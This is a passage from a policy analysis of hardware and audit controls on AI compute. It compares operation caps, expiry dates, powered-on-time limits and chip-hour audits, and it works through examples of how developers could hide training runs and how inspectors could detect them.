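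The two limits coincide at one level of utilization, which the regulator can calculate by dividing the allowance by the most the chip could do in 60 days (5.2 million seconds):

**10^21 ÷ (10^15 × 5.2 × 10^6) ≈ 19%**

Chips that average more than 19% reach the operations limit first, and chips that average less reach the time limit first. The regulator sets this threshold by choosing the two limits.

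A rule that stopped chips only after they reached both limits would be much weaker. A chip at its peak rate could perform 5.2 × 10^21 operations in the 60 days, five times the allowance, and a chip generating text could run for all 231 days.

A rolling cap limits the operations in any period of a given length, such as any 365 days in a row. Under a calendar-year cap, an owner can use two allowances back to back. For example, an owner with 50,000 of the example chips might have a cap of 1.3 × 10^26 operations per calendar year. At 40% utilization, the owner could use one year's allowance in its last 75 days and the next year's in its first 75, for a total of 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 150 days. Under a rolling 365-day cap of the same size, the owner would use up the allowance by 31 December and have to wait until the following October to continue.

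The rolling cap needs dated readings. Daily ones would be enough, and the owner's records could store them instead of the chips.

Avellar and Grunewald discuss a possible American rule that would limit how many operations foreign cloud companies could supply to customers outside the United States and require reports twice a year. If the limit applied to each half-year separately, customers could use two allowances back to back under this rule too. As of July 2026, American export regulations did not directly cover cloud access.

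### Hours first, operations later

Under the audit that Avellar and Grunewald propose, a cloud company would collect its allocation logs, billing records and any measurements of utilization or power. It would add up each customer's operations across all jobs and compare the total with the hours it had billed. The audit is fairly intrusive, so they suggest confining it to customers in high-risk countries who rent more than a certain number of GPU-hours in a quarter, a threshold they don't specify.

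A regulator could derive the ceiling on chip-hours from the training run that the rule is meant to catch. At the example chip's 8-bit peak of 2 × 10^15 operations per second, 10^26 operations take at least 14 million chip-hours. If no developer would spend more than 18 months on a run, the quarterly ceiling is a sixth of that, or 2.3 million chip-hours, which is equivalent to about 1,060 chips running without a break. A customer who stayed below the ceiling in all six quarters couldn't reach 10^26 operations on those chips, so the cloud company wouldn't need to count that customer's operations.

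Faster chips would lower the ceiling. If their peak rate were 2.5 times as high, it would fall to about 0.9 million chip-hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the threshold for a related check, on customers' lines of business, be reviewed periodically or tied to the computing power produced each year. Tying the ceiling to production would raise it as the industry grew. That makes sense if the regulator wants to audit only the largest customers, but not if it wants to catch every run of 10^26 operations.

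Chip-hours work well as a filter because flagging a company by mistake does little harm. A company that rents 3 million chip-hours to generate text will exceed the ceiling, but the only consequence is that someone counts its operations. The filter can still miss a developer who divides a run among several cloud companies, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that these companies share information.

### Checking declared operations against chip-hours

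According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary scheme all rely on computing figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Chip-hours could provide that check because outsiders can determine them more easily than operation counts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests placing electricity meters on the units that distribute power to each server, and using cameras and tamper-evident packaging to reveal interference.

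Suppose the example cluster of 10,000 chips runs for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. It can perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time using 16-bit numbers. Dividing a developer's declared total by this maximum gives the implied utilization. The table shows three possible declarations, all for 16-bit training.

| Declared operations | Implied utilization | Assessment | Possible innocent explanation |
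|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10^25 | 39% | Plausible | None needed |
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 10% | Too low for ordinary training | The chips were idle for most of the month |
| 3.1 × 10^25 | 120% | Impossible with 16-bit numbers | The developer used 8-bit numbers, so the true figure is 60% |

If an innocent explanation is true, other records should support it. If the chips trained at 40% utilization for a quarter of the month and waited for repairs the rest of the time, they would perform 2.6 × 10^24 operations. At 700 watts per chip while training and 100 watts while idle, the cluster would use about 1,800 megawatt-hours, compared with about 5,000 for a full month of training. An electricity reading near 1,800 and a log of hardware faults would support the developer's account, while a reading near 5,000 would contradict it.

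Repeated calculations would explain only part of the gap. If the chips performed 1.5 operations for every one declared, a true utilization of 40% would appear as 27% in the declared operations, which is still far above 10%.

The developer should also have to explain the impossible declaration, even though it overstates the work. Declaring too few operations helps a developer stay below a threshold. But if inspectors use the declared work to account for a data centre's chip-hours, extra declared operations can hide hours that the chips spent on something secret.

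*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes this kind of accounting as a way for developers to prove that they have not done a large training run. They would show what every job was for and that the operations from all jobs add up to the total capacity of their data centres. In practice, the operations would never reach the theoretical capacity. At 40% utilization, the example cluster falls short by 1.9 × 10^26 operations a year, which is more than enough for a secret training run of 10^26 operations.

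*Verifying International Agreements on AI* allows for this by converting the declared operations back into hours:

**chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (3,600 × peak rate × assumed utilization)**

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization. At 40%, a declaration of 1.0 × 10^25 operations accounts for 6.9 million of the cluster's 7.2 million chip-hours. At 60%, it accounts for only 4.6 million. An honest developer that achieved 39% utilization would then appear to have 2.6 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for another 5.6 × 10^24 operations.

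A low assumption creates the opposite risk. If the inspector assumed 40% but the developer had achieved 60%, the declared work would have taken 4.6 million chip-hours and left 2.6 million for secret work, but the inspector would count only 0.3 million as unexplained.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends assuming a high utilization, so that nobody can hide hours of chip use by running chips more efficiently than the inspector expects. It reports that utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and the hardware, and that training commonly reaches around 50%. To avoid accusing honest developers, inspectors could assume the best utilization that similar projects have achieved instead of a theoretical extreme. They could also help a developer reach that level, and possibly be paid from the savings. But between rival countries, this would mean giving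 the other side better technology.

Another option in the same paper is to estimate from electricity use how many operations the chips physically performed, and limit how many they may perform for each declared operation. A limit of one would leave no room to disguise secret work as recomputation, but it would also make training considerably less efficient. It would have little effect on text generation, which doesn't normally involve recomputation.

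None of these checks covers chips that the inspector doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the others probably have ordinary owners, but an inspector who found an implied utilization of 40% at every declared site would learn nothing about chips at an undeclared one.

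### Four rules applied to four fleets

Suppose a regulator gives every chip one allowance on 1 January and does not renew it. The regulator wants a fleet of 10,000 chips to perform at most 3.1 × 10^25 operations on that allowance, and wants every chip to stop by day 90. The example cluster would perform that many operations in 90 days of steady training at 40% utilization.

The regulator could write the allowance in four ways, all of them illustrations:

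- **Operations only:** each chip may perform 3.1 × 10^21 operations.
- **Calendar time only:** each chip may run until day 90.
- **Powered-on time only:** each chip may be switched on for 90 days in total.
- **Operations with expiry:** each chip may perform 3.1 × 10^21 operations, but none after day 90.

Each of the four fleets has 10,000 chips. The first trains steadily at 40% utilization, and the second generates text for users at 5%. The third stays in storage for 180 days and then trains at 60%, the top of the usual range. The fourth trains at 40% on newer chips with 2.5 times the peak rate. The table shows when each fleet stops and how much work it does, in units of 10^24 operations.

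| Fleet | Operations only | Calendar time only | Powered-on time only | Operations with expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady training | Day 90, 31 | Day 90, 31 | Day 90, 31 | Day 90, 31 |
| Light service to users | Day 720, 31 | Day 90, 4 | Day 90, 4 | Day 90, 4 |
| Storage, then full use | Day 240, 31 | Never starts, 0 | Day 270, 47 | Never starts, 0 |
| Newer chips | Day 36, 31 | Day 90, 78 | Day 90, 78 | Day 36, 31 |

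All four rules treat the steady training fleet identically, so a regulator has to compare them on the other fleets, where their results differ. In the next table, a rule misses a fleet if it lets the fleet exceed either of the regulator's limits. In ordinary times, when the regulator is willing to renew, a rule burdens a fleet needlessly if the owner has to renew or loses allowance after doing far less work than the limit permits.

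| Rule | Restrains | Misses | Burdens needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations only | Steady training, newer chips | Light service, stored chips | None |
| Calendar time only | Steady training, light service, stored chips | Newer chips | Light service, stored chips |
| Powered-on time only | Steady training, light service | Stored chips, newer chips | Light service |
| Operations with expiry | All four | None | Light service, stored chips |

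Powered-on time does worst, because it lets the stored fleet start late and the newer fleet do two and a half times the intended work. Operations with expiry meets both of the regulator's aims, which is unsurprising because it has a limit for each. A regulator who cared only about the date would get the same protection from calendar time, without requiring owners of newer chips to renew every 36 days.

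A later expiry date would reduce the burden. If the operations expired on day 120, the training fleet would have 30 days to spare for repairs, and the text service would need about three renewals a year instead of four. However, the text service could run 30 days longer after the regulator refused to renew. The stored fleet would still lose its whole allowance, so its owner would need a way to request a replacement.

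Adding a date doesn't solve the problem of pooled chips. An owner with 40,000 of the older chips could still perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days under any of the four rules.

### Several measures or one

O'Gara and colleagues give two reasons to meter several quantities: redundant readings make tampering harder, and regulators keep some flexibility if the main inputs to AI development change. Heim and colleagues want to measure both the total number of operations and their rate, to catch runs split between providers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue more generally that every verification tool is imperfect and that combining tools can cover the weaknesses of each.

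Proposals for AI treaties already combine several kinds of control. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include reports on the use of computing power, three include licences enforced by firmware, and two restrict the rate or precision of a chip's arithmetic. But including several controls in a treaty is easier than building several meters into a chip, because different organisations can run the controls.

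Even when the readings are independent, a second meter can add false alarms. Suppose two independent meters each detect 90% of cheating, and each wrongly flags 1% of honest chips a month. If the regulator investigates whenever either meter raises an alarm, it detects 99% of the cheating but flags about 199 chips a month in an honest fleet of 10,000, compared with 100 for one meter. If it investigates only when both raise an alarm, it flags about one honest chip a month but detects only 81% of the cheating.

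Petrie recommends comparing several readings on the chip, and argues that a mismatch has to trigger a penalty, such as discarding the rest of the current licence. Otherwise, an owner could ignore the mismatch. At the false-alarm rate above, that penalty would interrupt about 199 compliant chips a month. Even a few interruptions could seriously disrupt a training run that uses all 10,000 chips together. Ordering an inspection instead would cause less disruption, but the chip could then no longer enforce the rule alone.

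The argument for flexibility is stronger. If developers shift more of their computing from training to generating answers, an operation count could stay low even while chips run all day. A regulator who had already recorded hours of use could write a new rule without waiting years for chips with new meters. This supports recording several quantities, but not limiting them all from the start.

Petrie makes the main case for simplicity with his 2024 design, which limits only clock cycles. He estimated that in the best case a firmware update could bring it to new and existing chips within 12 months, while a sturdier hardware version would take two to four years. Adding an end date would also require a trustworthy clock, which could delay the design, and the end date might add little if the regulator already limits how many licences an owner can save.

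Starting with a simple rule needn't prevent a more detailed one later. Petrie would use the same licence format for the hardware version, and says another firmware update could add finer controls. But that update could only use quantities the chip can already record, so manufacturers would still need to build any new meters into chips several years ahead.

Using fewer measures can also protect trade secrets. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the more of a chip's activity a monitoring component can access, the greater the risk of leaks. Leaks could reveal one developer's breakthroughs to others and speed up the competition between them. Even two simple totals reveal more together than either alone. A competitor can calculate from 7.2 million chip-hours and 1.0 × 10^25 operations that a developer achieved 39% utilization.

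However, a chip can enforce a limit without reporting anything. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips apply agreed rules locally to reduce the need for data sharing, and a chip could check its operation count and the date this way. If an inspector needs to compare hours with operations, an auditor could report only whether the implied utilization is within an agreed range, such as 20% to 60%. The objection about secrecy therefore applies mainly to detailed reports and is a weak argument against having two limits on one chip.

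Recording several quantities is easier to justify than limiting several. A second limit is worth adding when it closes a specific gap, as an expiry date does for stored chips, and a second record is most useful when someone other than the chip's owner keeps it. Without such a gap or an independent record, using one measure is cheaper and causes fewer false alarms than using both.

A regulator who sets two limits also has to decide what the chip should do if one meter breaks. If the chip stopped whenever its operation meter failed, an owner could lose work because of a fault. If it relied on the date alone, an owner could break the meter on purpose and do unlimited work until the licence expired. Instead, the chip could deduct operations at its highest possible rate until someone repaired the meter. At the example chip's 8-bit peak, an allowance of 3.1 × 10^21 operations would last 18 days.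 That would give the owner some time to arrange a repair, and breaking the meter on purpose would provide no extra operations.
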